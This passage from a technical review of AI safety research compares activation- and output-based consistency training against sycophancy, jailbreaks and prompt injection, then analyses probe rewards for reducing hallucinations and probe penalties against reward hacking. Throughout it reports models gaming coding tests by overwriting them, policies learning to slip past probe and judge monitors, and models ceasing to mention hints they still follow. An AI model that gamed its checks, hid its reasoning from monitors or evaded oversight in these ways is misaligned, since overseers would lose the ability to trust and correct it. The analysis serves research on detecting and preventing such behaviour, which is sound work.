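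The main objection is that the tests were narrow. The training prompts and the burglar test share a theft, a character and a question about which room to suggest. If the model were the one stealing, it would presumably choose the room containing the object. Making its activations similar when it advises Bob may therefore have taught it to name that room, which lowers the measured deception rate without making the model more honest in general. The rates are too far below 50% to be explained by random guessing, but this explanation remains possible. The larger models did very well on the treasure hunt and the escape room, which have different stories, but both still test whether the model misleads Bob about a hidden object. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scenarios may not represent complex tasks, and they leave tests in which a model conceals its intentions for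 a long time to future work.

### Activation consistency training and its output-based counterpart

Neither experiment shows whether a loss on activations works better than a similar loss on outputs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the two on jailbreaks and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In both cases, a model that responds well to a plain request responds badly once something that should be irrelevant is added to the prompt. The researchers therefore trained models to respond to the prompt with the addition as they would to the plain one.

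Suppose the clean prompt is "Which planet is larger? (A) Mars (B) Jupiter", and the wrapped prompt begins with "I think it's A, but what do you think?" Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which comes from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues, uses only outputs. The initial model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer y more probable after the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT = − Σₜ log π_θ( yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

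This is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no answers at all:

L_ACT = average over layers l and positions t of ‖ h_θ,l,t(wrapped) − h₀,l,t(clean) ‖²

The target h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the initial model. The loss covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that are the same in both versions, because training on all positions led to divergent behaviour. In the planet example, these tokens include the question. Attention carries information from the user's hint to the question's tokens, and the loss penalises the resulting difference in their activations. If the activations matched perfectly, the first token of the answer would have the same probabilities as without the hint. But the hint could still affect later tokens, because the loss does not cover the response.

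Before training, Irpan and colleagues estimated what a perfect match might achieve by copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at one layer raised the figure to only 65%, which supports the argument for covering several layers.

They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's reasoning mode turned off. They gave the ACT loss a weight of only 10⁻⁴ because even small gradients from activations could change behaviour considerably. The table gives results before training, after ACT and after BCT, in that order. From left to right, the result columns show how often the model resisted a wrong suggestion, how often jailbreaks from the ClearHarm dataset succeeded, and how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble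 harmful ones.

| Model | Resisted suggestion | Jailbreak succeeded | Answered harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 64 / 62% | 54 / 17 / 2% | 95 / 93 / 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 82 / 80% | 71 / 14 / 4% | 93 / 95 / 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 73 / 74% | 89 / 72 / 34% | 98 / 100 / 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 80 / 80% | 76 / 56 / 11% | 97 / 100 / 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89% | 68 / 52 / 3% | 98 / 95 / 73% |

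The two methods are about equal on sycophancy. BCT stops far more jailbreaks in every model, but it also makes the models refuse more harmless requests, especially Gemini. The harmless set has only 105 prompts, so small differences in the last column mean little. Part of BCT's increase in refusals comes from how the researchers chose among training runs, and milder settings refused fewer harmless requests. The choice of run does not explain why ACT stopped fewer jailbreaks, since ACT did not reduce them much in any of the Gemini runs.

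Irpan and colleagues found that ACT was at best slightly better than BCT, though they had expected it to be either too hard to train or clearly better. BCT is easier to use because it doesn't require access to activations. Training Gemini with both losses gave nearly the same results as BCT alone, possibly because BCT's gradients were much larger.

The two methods also changed the model differently. As BCT trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers to both prompts, the distance between the prompts' activations increased, as in the two-number example. ACT kept the activations close but did little to reduce BCT's loss. Good results from BCT are therefore not evidence that the model has stopped representing the irrelevant cue.

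### What later studies found

Researchers published several follow-ups in 2026, and BCT's advantage on jailbreaks did not hold up everywhere. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared the methods on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To either loss they added

λ · (the same loss on harmless prompts)

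where both prompts in each pair are the same, so this term keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original. Against an attacker trained specifically to defeat each model, ACT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from nearly 100% to nearly zero in three of the five models. BCT also helped, but less reliably.

The same study tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document divert a model from its task. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT worked better against a fixed set of attacks. On one benchmark, 4.4% of these attacks succeeded with BCT, compared with 29.6% with ACT. ACT worked better against the trained attacker, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% with BCT. Phi-4-reasoning resisted attacks better with BCT but became somewhat worse at its ordinary work. Neither method protected Gemma 4.

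Shah and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in where each loss applies. BCT trained on all of the model's reasoning, whereas ACT applied to about six tokens just before it. When the researchers supplied reasoning that already favoured compliance, models trained with BCT often complied, while those trained with ACT still refused. This suggests that ACT changes the decision before the model starts reasoning. ACT's success with so few tokens also makes a short overlap between prompts an unlikely explanation for its weakness in DeepMind's study. However, the two studies used different models, attacks and amounts of data (about 100 training pairs compared with around 1,000), so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

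ACT has a clearer limitation when the problem arises during the response. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT with ACT and two variants, which match attention weights and the activations inside the feed-forward networks, respectively. All three internal methods worked well when the misleading text was part of a question. None gave a useful training signal when an attacker had written the start of the model's reply, whereas BCT eliminated the extra compliance that these attacks caused. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the prompt's activations are the same whatever the reply says, and the loss has nothing to correct.

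The internal methods also made Gemma 3 27B's responses more distressed when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, while BCT reduced this distress almost to zero. But using BCT to train the model against distress raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping. Using BCT to train it against jailbreaks left their success rate at 51%, although Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76% to 11% in the same model with different data and training settings. These results vary too much to support a general ranking of the two methods yet.

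Both methods also depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied them to models deliberately trained to misbehave. ACT reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. But ACT increased sycophancy by 19 points and BCT by 10, although the direction of BCT's effect was not statistically reliable. The models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training targets contained the same fault. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this problem with jailbreaks by keeping only prompts to which the model originally responded safely. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking declined because it took many different forms, while sycophantic answers followed a stable pattern that training could reinforce. The dependence on clean-prompt behavior is a serious limitation for a developer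 who does not know what is wrong with a model, because the target activations can be just as faulty as the ones they replace.

Training may also lead a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B were much less likely to mention a misleading hint when it had changed their answer. This makes their reasoning less useful to a chain-of-thought monitor. The researchers instead used an output-based reward that depends only on how often the model chooses the suggested answer, leaving the rest of the response free. This reduced the influence of unfamiliar types of hint at least as well as BCT did, and largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the hint. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT has the same flaw as BCT, because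 matching all of the activations also constrains whether the model mentions the hint, but they did not test this.

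## Probe scores as rewards and the hallucination experiment

A loss computed on activations changes them directly. A probe used as a reward scores a rollout only after the policy has written it, and training then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. This prevents one way of evading the probe but still allows another.

### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

When a probe reads the policy's own activations, the exact gradient of the expected reward has the two terms introduced earlier. To see where they come from, write the expected reward for a prompt x as

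J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R_θ(x, y)

A change in the weights alters both the probabilities and the rewards, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ_y R · ∇π + Σ_y π · ∇R

Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both sums are averages over the policy's rollouts:

∇J = E[ R · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇R ]

The first term acts on the choice of text, the second on the activations behind it.

For example, suppose a policy gives a true or a false answer with equal probability, and a truthfulness probe scores the true answer 0.8 and the false one 0.2. One parameter, u, sets the log-odds of the true answer. Another, v, adds to the probe's total before the sigmoid but doesn't affect the choice of answer. The slope of the expected reward is 0.15 with respect to u and 0.16 with respect to v, so the exact gradient increases both. But once v reached 4, the true answer would score 0.995 and the false one 0.93, so choosing the true answer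 would increase the reward very little.

Standard policy-gradient methods follow only the first term. In the example, v has no effect on the probability of either answer, so ∇log π is zero for v and training doesn't change it. Only u increases, and the policy gives the truthful answer more often. Ignoring the second term gives the wrong gradient when the probe is on the policy, but the error helps the developer.

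The protection is weaker in a real network because the same weights determine both the words and the activations. An update that makes one answer more likely also shifts the activations, which may happen to make the probe less accurate. But no term in the update specifically favours shifts that raise the probe's score on the same text.

### Pressure through the choice of text

The first term makes a high-scoring rollout more likely, regardless of why it scored high. Suppose the policy writes 32 corrections of a false claim. Four are accurate and score 0.9, four are wrong but also score 0.9 because of their wording, and the remaining 24 score 0.3. The mean is 0.45, so the accurate corrections and the overrated ones have the same advantage, and the update makes both more likely.

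The long-run result depends on which responses the policy can easily write. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so two responses with the same score keep the same relative probability. If the starting model writes accurate corrections ten times as often as overrated ones with the same score, the ratio stays at ten to one.

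The danger is that some wrong text may score higher than any accurate text the policy can produce. With β = 0.1, scoring 0.3 higher multiplies the odds of the wrong text by e³, or about 20, which is enough to reverse that ratio. A probe reward is therefore safest when the policy can easily find good answers and few bad answers score higher.

If the probe reads a frozen copy instead of the policy, E[∇R] is zero and the standard policy gradient is exact. The copy keeps drift in the policy's activations from affecting the reward. In announcing their hallucination experiment, Prasad and colleagues say that the frozen copy stops gradients from flowing through the probes, but a standard policy gradient doesn't flow through the probes even without the copy.

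### How the experiment worked

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). They used it to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters and 48 layers.

The researchers started by collecting labels. They had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, four times each, and told it to include plenty of detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the checkable claims in each answer, about 65 on average, and checked each claim twice using web search. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of roughly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not, and the rest were unsettled.

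The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to serve as a monitor. The localization probe, a small transformer, marks where each claim begins and ends. The classification probe, which uses attention, estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. The monitor flags the claim if this estimate is at least 0.7.

When the monitor flags a claim, the policy writes a short follow-up in a separate context, where the prompt presents the claim as a student's work that a grader has questioned. The policy can maintain the claim, correct it by supplying the right fact, or retract it by saying it doesn't know. Before this training, Gemini judged that only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of its retractions withdrew what they should have.

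Two more probes provide the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. Each estimates the probability that Gemini would judge the follow-up successful, and each had an AUC of 0.88 on held-out data. During training, all four probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The paper describes the reward as the probe's score multiplied by ratings of legibility and substantiveness. The original Gemma supplies both ratings by reading the follow-up, and since each is a yes or a no, they work as gates:

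| Follow-up | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or refers to the exercise itself | 0 |
| Maintains the claim | 0 |
| Corrects the claim | Correction probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Retracts the claim | Retraction probe's score minus λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

A correction can earn at most 0.65 unless it replaces the false detail with an equally specific one. The quantity λ keeps the policy from retracting everything. It starts at zero and rises at each step by 0.2 times the amount by which the share of retractions exceeds a 40% target. If 60% of the follow-ups are retractions, λ rises by 0.04.

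Training ran for 360 steps with 32,768 follow-ups per step, in groups of 32 for the same claim. The researchers also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, but they replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so in the second half of training the penalty no longer held the policy close to the original Gemma.

The policy quickly learned the easiest way to score well, which was to retract claims rather than correct them. Before training, Gemma successfully corrected or retracted 17% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught. After 60 steps the figure was 53%, but nearly all of these were retractions, and the share it corrected had fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. As λ made retractions less rewarding, the policy learned to correct more. At step 360 the total was almost unchanged at 52%, with 16.5% corrected and 35.7% retracted.

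### Where the 58% comes from

RLFR's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This figure is for the trained policy combined with the monitor, which inserts follow-ups into the answer while the policy is writing it. For each flagged claim, the system also generated 32 follow-ups and used the probes to choose one.

On the 999 test questions, the original Gemma averaged 17.5 hallucinations per answer. The trained policy averaged 15.8, and inserting follow-ups as it wrote reduced this to 9.6. Of those 9.6, the monitor caught 5.4, and the follow-ups fixed or properly retracted 3.1. The follow-ups also retracted 0.9 true claims per answer, which the researchers subtract, for a net gain of 2.2. That left 7.4 hallucinations per answer, 58% fewer than the original Gemma.

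The per-run results in the paper allow the same calculation for other set-ups. Each figure is a percentage of the original model's hallucinations.

| Set-up | Policy itself | Effect on later text | Direct fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, follow-ups inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained policy, follow-ups kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained policy, follow-ups inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
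| Trained policy, best of 32 inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

With one follow-up per claim, training raised the total reduction in hallucinations from 31% to 57%. The monitor and the untrained model therefore accounted for more than half of the headline figure, but training removed over a third of the hallucinations that remained.

The 10% reduction in hallucinations in the policy's own answers is the clearest evidence that training changed the model. It is also a side effect, because the reward applied only to the follow-ups. Learning to withdraw doubtful claims apparently made the policy slightly less likely to make them in the first place.

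The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the effect of inserted follow-ups on the text after them, possibly because the model stops building on an error once it has corrected it. But inserting the untrained Gemma's follow-ups reduced hallucinations by 26%, even though only about 21% of them were successful. An interruption may make the model more cautious even when its content is wrong. In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues likewise attribute some of this reduction to inserting follow-ups rather than to their quality. The paper doesn't report a test with follow-ups inserted at random points, which would show how much the monitor's choice of claims contributes.

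A more cautious policy could also have lowered the hallucination count by making fewer claims, but without inserted follow-ups, answers contained almost as many claims after training (63.4) as before (63.6). With inserted follow-ups, the number fell to 59.1, a drop far too small to explain the result. The share of claims that were hallucinations fell from about 28% to 16%, even before counting direct fixes.

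### Costs to correct answers

The monitor is fairly precise but misses many hallucinations. With follow-ups inserted, 85% of its flags were correct, and it caught 56% of hallucinations. With follow-ups kept separate, the figures were 88% and 61%.

A false alarm would do no harm if the policy defended the true claim. The untrained Gemma did so between 29% and 44% of the time, but after training the policy almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earns zero, while even the worst correction or retraction that passes the gates earns some reward. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had mentioned a sculptor, apparently as part of a legal hypothetical, and then "corrected" itself by saying that no such sculptor was known. The policy did what the reward favoured, so the fault lies in how the researchers combined the scores, and this is not a case of evading a probe.

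Inserted follow-ups can also disrupt an answer. In about 3% of cases, the policy wrongly denied something central to the question and then kept retracting what it wrote next. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, it wrote midway through its answer that it had never heard of the case.

General ability seems mostly intact. Scores on ten benchmarks moved by at most two percentage points, and the largest fall was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The evidence on mathematics is weak, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on the MATH dataset in the researchers' set-up, compared with the 83.8% that Google reports. Gemini judged unlabelled pairs of answers from the two models and chose the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 pairs.

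### Probes compared with Gemma's own verdicts

The comparison mentioned earlier between the probes and Gemma's own grades used follow-ups from the untrained model. For each flagged claim, Prasad and colleagues found the action that Gemma chose most often, then picked the follow-up of that kind with the highest probe score or the highest grade from Gemma.

A single follow-up succeeded 17.1% of the time. Choosing among 256 follow-ups raised this to 34.5% with the probes and 21.8% with Gemma's grades. The gap is 12.6 points when calculated from the per-run results, somewhat smaller than the "nearly 15" in the paper's text. Most of the gap comes from corrections. Follow-ups chosen with the probes fixed the error 14.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% for those chosen with Gemma's grades.

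In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why a model would fail to use information it appears to have. It may be unclear to Gemma that users want accuracy, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident hallucinations, particularly because fact-checking is hard to build into reinforcement learning. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little connection to the parts that write the answer.

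A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the correction probe was trained on 489,260 of Gemini's verdicts, whereas Gemma was only prompted to give a grade. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma to grade using the same verdicts. Without that test, the comparison shows that a trained probe is better than an untrained judge, but not how much of the difference comes from reading activations.

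In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also trained a policy on Gemma's own verdicts, and the policy hallucinated more than before training. They considered it too expensive to repeat the experiment with the final method, so this result is only suggestive. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the correction data, but gave it up after it raised the share of fixed errors by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

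Probes are also cheaper than using Gemini as the grader. The $344,064 estimate for Gemini assumes one web search for each of 9.8 million follow-ups, at $35 per thousand searches. The $3,818 figure for probe rewards is the price of 128 GPUs for about twelve and a half hours. The announcement gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for the rewards alone.

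Neither estimate includes the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini graded about 659,000 follow-ups to train the two reward probes, which comes to about $23,000 at the same price per search. With that included, a first training run costs about 13 times less than using Gemini throughout. The 90-fold saving applies to later runs that reuse the same probes.

### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

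Training could have changed the policy's activations so much that the probes no longer worked on them, even though the reward came from a frozen copy. The researchers checked this by running the probes on the trained policy, which also takes less compute in deployment because it doesn't require a second model.

The monitor still worked well after training, catching 61% of hallucinations in the trained policy, compared with 62% in the untrained Gemma, when run on each model's own activations. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 follow-ups, the chosen follow-ups succeeded 55.3% of the time with the policy's activations and 55.5% with the frozen copy's.

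That second check is less sensitive than it looks, because a single follow-up from the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time and choosing among 32 added only about three points. In the untrained model, the same procedure added nearly 14. So even a badly damaged probe could have lowered the total only slightly. A difference would be easier to see in the share of errors fixed, which selection raised from 16.5% to about 23%, but there too the two sources of activations gave almost the same result. The reward probes most likely still worked after training, but measuring their AUC directly on the trained policy would settle it.

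### How far the result can be trusted

Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for the policy to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, though they add that this might change with more training. The evidence supports a narrower claim. The probes read a frozen copy, so the policy could not have raised its reward by changing its activations. The experiment therefore tests whether the policy would exploit text that the probes overrate, not whether changing activations is harder for a model than changing behaviour. The steady rise in corrections that Gemini accepted suggests that the policy didn't exploit such text on a large scale.

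In one of the paper's examples, a failed correction still received a probe score of 0.785. The policy mishandled 42% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, and the paper doesn't report how the probes scored those follow-ups. A rise in the scores of unsuccessful follow-ups during training would have been an early sign of evasion.

A more serious problem is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final policy, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes learn to reward it, the policy learns to write it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should have exposed gross errors, but they give no error rate. Using a grader from another company, or having people fact-check a random sample of the final answers, would be a much better test.

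Gemini was also sometimes lenient about what counted as a fix. In several of the randomly chosen examples that it marked as fixed, the policy had replaced a false detail with a general statement. In one, the policy replaced an invented 2010 study on cancer cells with the remark that numerous studies had explored the subject. This is better for the reader, but it isn't what most people would expect from a corrected fact.

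The experiment also doesn't show that the reward had to come from activations. Prasad and colleagues could have tested this by training an ordinary reward model on the same 489,260 verdicts and comparing the resulting policies. RLFR's demonstrated benefit is that a probe requiring little compute was good enough to train on, which is useful even if a text-based model requiring similar compute would have done as well.

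The task also gave the policy unusually little incentive to mislead the probe, because a policy that doesn't know the right fact can still earn a good reward by honestly retracting the claim. That incentive would be much stronger in tasks where the honest answer earns much less than the dishonest one. Training changed the model fairly little, with an average KL divergence from the original model below 0.02 per token on the claims themselves. These results come from three training runs with one model of modest size, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions.

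Finally, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. In mid-2026 it announced that it had reproduced RLFR on Silico, its $1,000-a-month research platform. This is some evidence that the method works more than once, but it doesn't address the choice of grader or the missing comparison with a text-based reward. No independent group appears to have published a reproduction.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, both consider such techniques immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models at present, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with them, *Don't Fight Backprop*. In a later Cognitive Revolution interview, *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam said that training against probes had produced mixed results and that the area was radically understudied. He suggested that probes might remain reliable under direct preference optimization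 but not in long runs of reinforcement learning. RLFR's 360 steps are too few to show whether he is right.

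## Probe penalties against reward hacking

In the hallucination experiment, a high probe score earned reward. Developers can also use a probe the other way round and subtract reward when it flags a rollout as a hack:

r′ = r − P · flag

Here flag is 1 if the probe's score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and P is the size of the penalty. Ideally, the number of flags falls because the policy stops hacking. But it also falls if the policy keeps hacking in ways the probe doesn't detect, so the probe's readings can't show which happened. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where researchers can run the real tests on every rollout and count the hacks directly.

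### Two encouraging results

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, introduced the coding task described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests. A rollout receives a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for its format. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems.

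Their probe was a logistic regression on layer 34, with an AUC of 0.99. They trained it on the original model's activations for honest answers and for hacks written by models that had already learned to hack this kind of problem. They set P to 3, so a flagged hack kept only the 0.5 reward for format. The model did not learn to hack in any of the three training runs with this penalty, and no run had more than three successful hacks in roughly 51,000 rollouts.

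The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet it did better than a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have been detecting precursors of hacking. A simpler explanation is that the two figures aren't comparable. When almost no rollout is a hack, nearly all of a monitor's errors must be false alarms, so 80% accuracy means that the probe penalised about a fifth of honest rollouts, and it could still have caught most hacks.

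Three runs is a small sample, and a developer would not normally have a collection of hacks from the task being trained. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided needing one. Their method, Advantage Modification, uses a direction in the activations derived from ordinary sentences with no code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, each contrasting a plan to game a measure with a plan to do the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get the "shortcut" direction d, which ranked the other 20 pairs correctly.

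During training, each rollout gets a score s = h·d, which they standardise within the group of 16 answers to the same prompt:

z = (s − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

In the more effective of their two versions, the reward becomes

r′ = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

GRPO then computes the advantages from r′. Wu and Tang call this a discount, but with α = 2, the value in their main tests, it can make the reward negative. A rollout with z = 1 has its reward multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.73 = −0.46, so a successful hack earns −1.6 instead of 3.5. A rollout barely above the group's average earns about zero. With α = 1, the same hack would keep about a quarter of its reward, which may be why raising α from 1 to 2 cut one model's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

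The table shows how often two small models hacked after training and how many new problems they solved when they could not touch the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked / solved |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 99.9 / 1.2% | 78.9 / 1.9% |
| Steering away from the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3 / 6.1% | 53.4 / 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 / 8.1% | 23.6 / 4.3% |
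| Advantage Modification | 24.9 / 12.0% | 15.1 / 5.1% |
| Training without access to the tests | 2.5 / 15.2% | 1.9 / 6.8% |

In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, Advantage Modification reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

These rates measure what the models did, so hacking really declined. But the trained models still hacked on about one problem in six or one in four, and the judge came fairly close with a general prompt and no access to activations. Wu and Tang also report that the shortcut direction barely moved during reinforcement learning, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between before and after. However, they measured this in models trained without the penalty, so it is unknown whether the direction still tracks hacking in the models trained against it.

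According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. All 16 answers to a prompt share that token, so they would have the same score and the penalty would never apply. The researchers presumably used a token in the answer, but the paper doesn't specify which one, and anyone reproducing the method would need to know.

### A larger study with weaker monitors

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues published a much larger study, with 670 training runs in all and ten seeds for each setting. The seed determines the order of the training data and other random choices. Qwen3-4B answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers added two tasks to the coding one:

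| Task | Reward | What counts as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests without solving the problem |
| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient | Endorsing a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests |
| Biography | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with double weight on detail | Adding many facts, most of them false |

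This time the researchers trained the probes on data from outside each task. They trained the coding probe on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, and it read layer 22 of the policy itself rather than a frozen copy. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen3-235B, received a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. On held-out coding answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 9.6%, and the judge caught 67% with a rate of 3.5%.

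With a penalty of 3 and 400 training steps, most runs learned to hack whichever monitor the researchers used. Policies trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model. The earlier success was therefore not repeated with a probe trained on other data and a run twice as long.

### What a penalty must achieve

Suppose a monitor catches a share d of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and that the policy solves a share s of problems when it tries. The average rewards in the coding task are then

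hacking: 3.5 − d·P

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − f·P

Wong and colleagues estimate that s is about 35% when hacking starts to spread. They simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping a random 10% of the true labels, so d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With P = 3, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The paper describes false alarms only on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45, but its figure of 1.25 is right only if they fall on all honest attempts.

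The same formula can be applied to the other monitors, using the error rates measured before training:

| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Hacking earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Coding probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

With the real probe, hacking paid better from the start, so the policy didn't need to evade anything. With the judge the two options were nearly equal, and a small loss of accuracy during training would tip the balance. In general, honest attempts earn more only if

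P > 3(1 − s) / (d − f)

which is 2.4 for the 90% monitor and 4.7 for the coding probe. Overall accuracy hides this difference, because a monitor can be right about most rollouts while missing half of the hacks.

Averaging across problems also hides the incentive to hack on hard ones. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and on a problem the policy can't solve, s is zero. Under the 90% monitor, an honest attempt then gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, compared with 0.8 for hacking. One of the three runs with this monitor in *Steering RL Training* learned to hack, which the post attributes to a penalty too small for such problems. It suggests a penalty of 4, which would reduce the reward for hacking to −0.1.

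This also explains why easier problems help. Wong and colleagues found that without a monitor, all runs learned to hack when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%. Doubling the training time on the easier problems hardly changed the result, so they did not merely delay the hacking. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini never settled into hacking once they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still did.

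### Why random errors do less damage

Average rewards can't be the whole explanation. Under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, hacking also earns more reward on average than not hacking, yet this monitor suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The likely reason is that the simulated monitor makes its errors at random. If there were ten equally common kinds of hack, a monitor with random errors would catch 90% of each kind, so the policy would gain nothing by switching between them. A real monitor might catch 99% of nine kinds and 9% of the tenth. It would also catch 90% overall, but the tenth kind would get an average reward of 3.5 − 0.09 × 3 = 3.23, almost the full amount. Training would make that kind more common, and the share of hacks caught would fall from the 90% its developers measured beforehand towards 9%, even though the monitor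 hadn't changed.

Adding a second monitor helps only if its errors differ from the first's. In three runs where the Qwen judge supplied the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training lost 30–34% on the same rollouts, so they evidently shared many of its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues also found that stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, although all four had performed similarly beforehand. Policies trained with the best judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM 5.1 worse.

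### Existing errors and representation drift

A probe that reads the policy is also subject to representation drift. To measure it, the researchers ran each rollout through both the trained policy and the original model:

drift = probe score on the policy's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

Suppose the probe scores hacks at 0.8 in both models early in training, and later scores new hacks at 0.5 in the original model but 0.2 in the policy. The original model hasn't changed, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 comes from a change in the text, which shows that the policy has found hacks the probe already underrated. The further fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is representation drift.

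In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first moved towards hacks that the probe scored too low. Drift came later, when hacking was already common. A developer who measured drift only at the end of training might conclude that drift had allowed the hacking to start, when the probe's existing errors were enough to start it.

The amount of drift depended on the probe's training data. Wong and colleagues trained a second coding probe on rollouts from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to hack. This probe caught 92% of hacks and had an AUC of 0.98. They then used it as a penalty in ten new runs, three of which reused the original runs' seeds.

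| Probe used as the penalty | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from outside the task | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on the task, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on the task, same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The task-specific probe suppressed hacking with both old and new seeds, but with new seeds its scores drifted at least as much as the weaker probe's. A lack of hacking therefore doesn't show that a probe still works. The scores didn't drift in the repeated runs, but this is of little practical use, because a developer would have to let a model learn to hack, fit a probe to the results, and then repeat the same run from the beginning. The task-specific probe also had an easier test, because the model started with a 38% success rate on the problems used, and some of them had appeared in the probe's training data.

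Drift was largest at layer 22, where the penalty probe was. Probes trained on the same data at other layers showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and a slight rise at layers 27 and 35. A developer could therefore detect drift by comparing layers, but probes trained on the same data may still share errors about particular texts.

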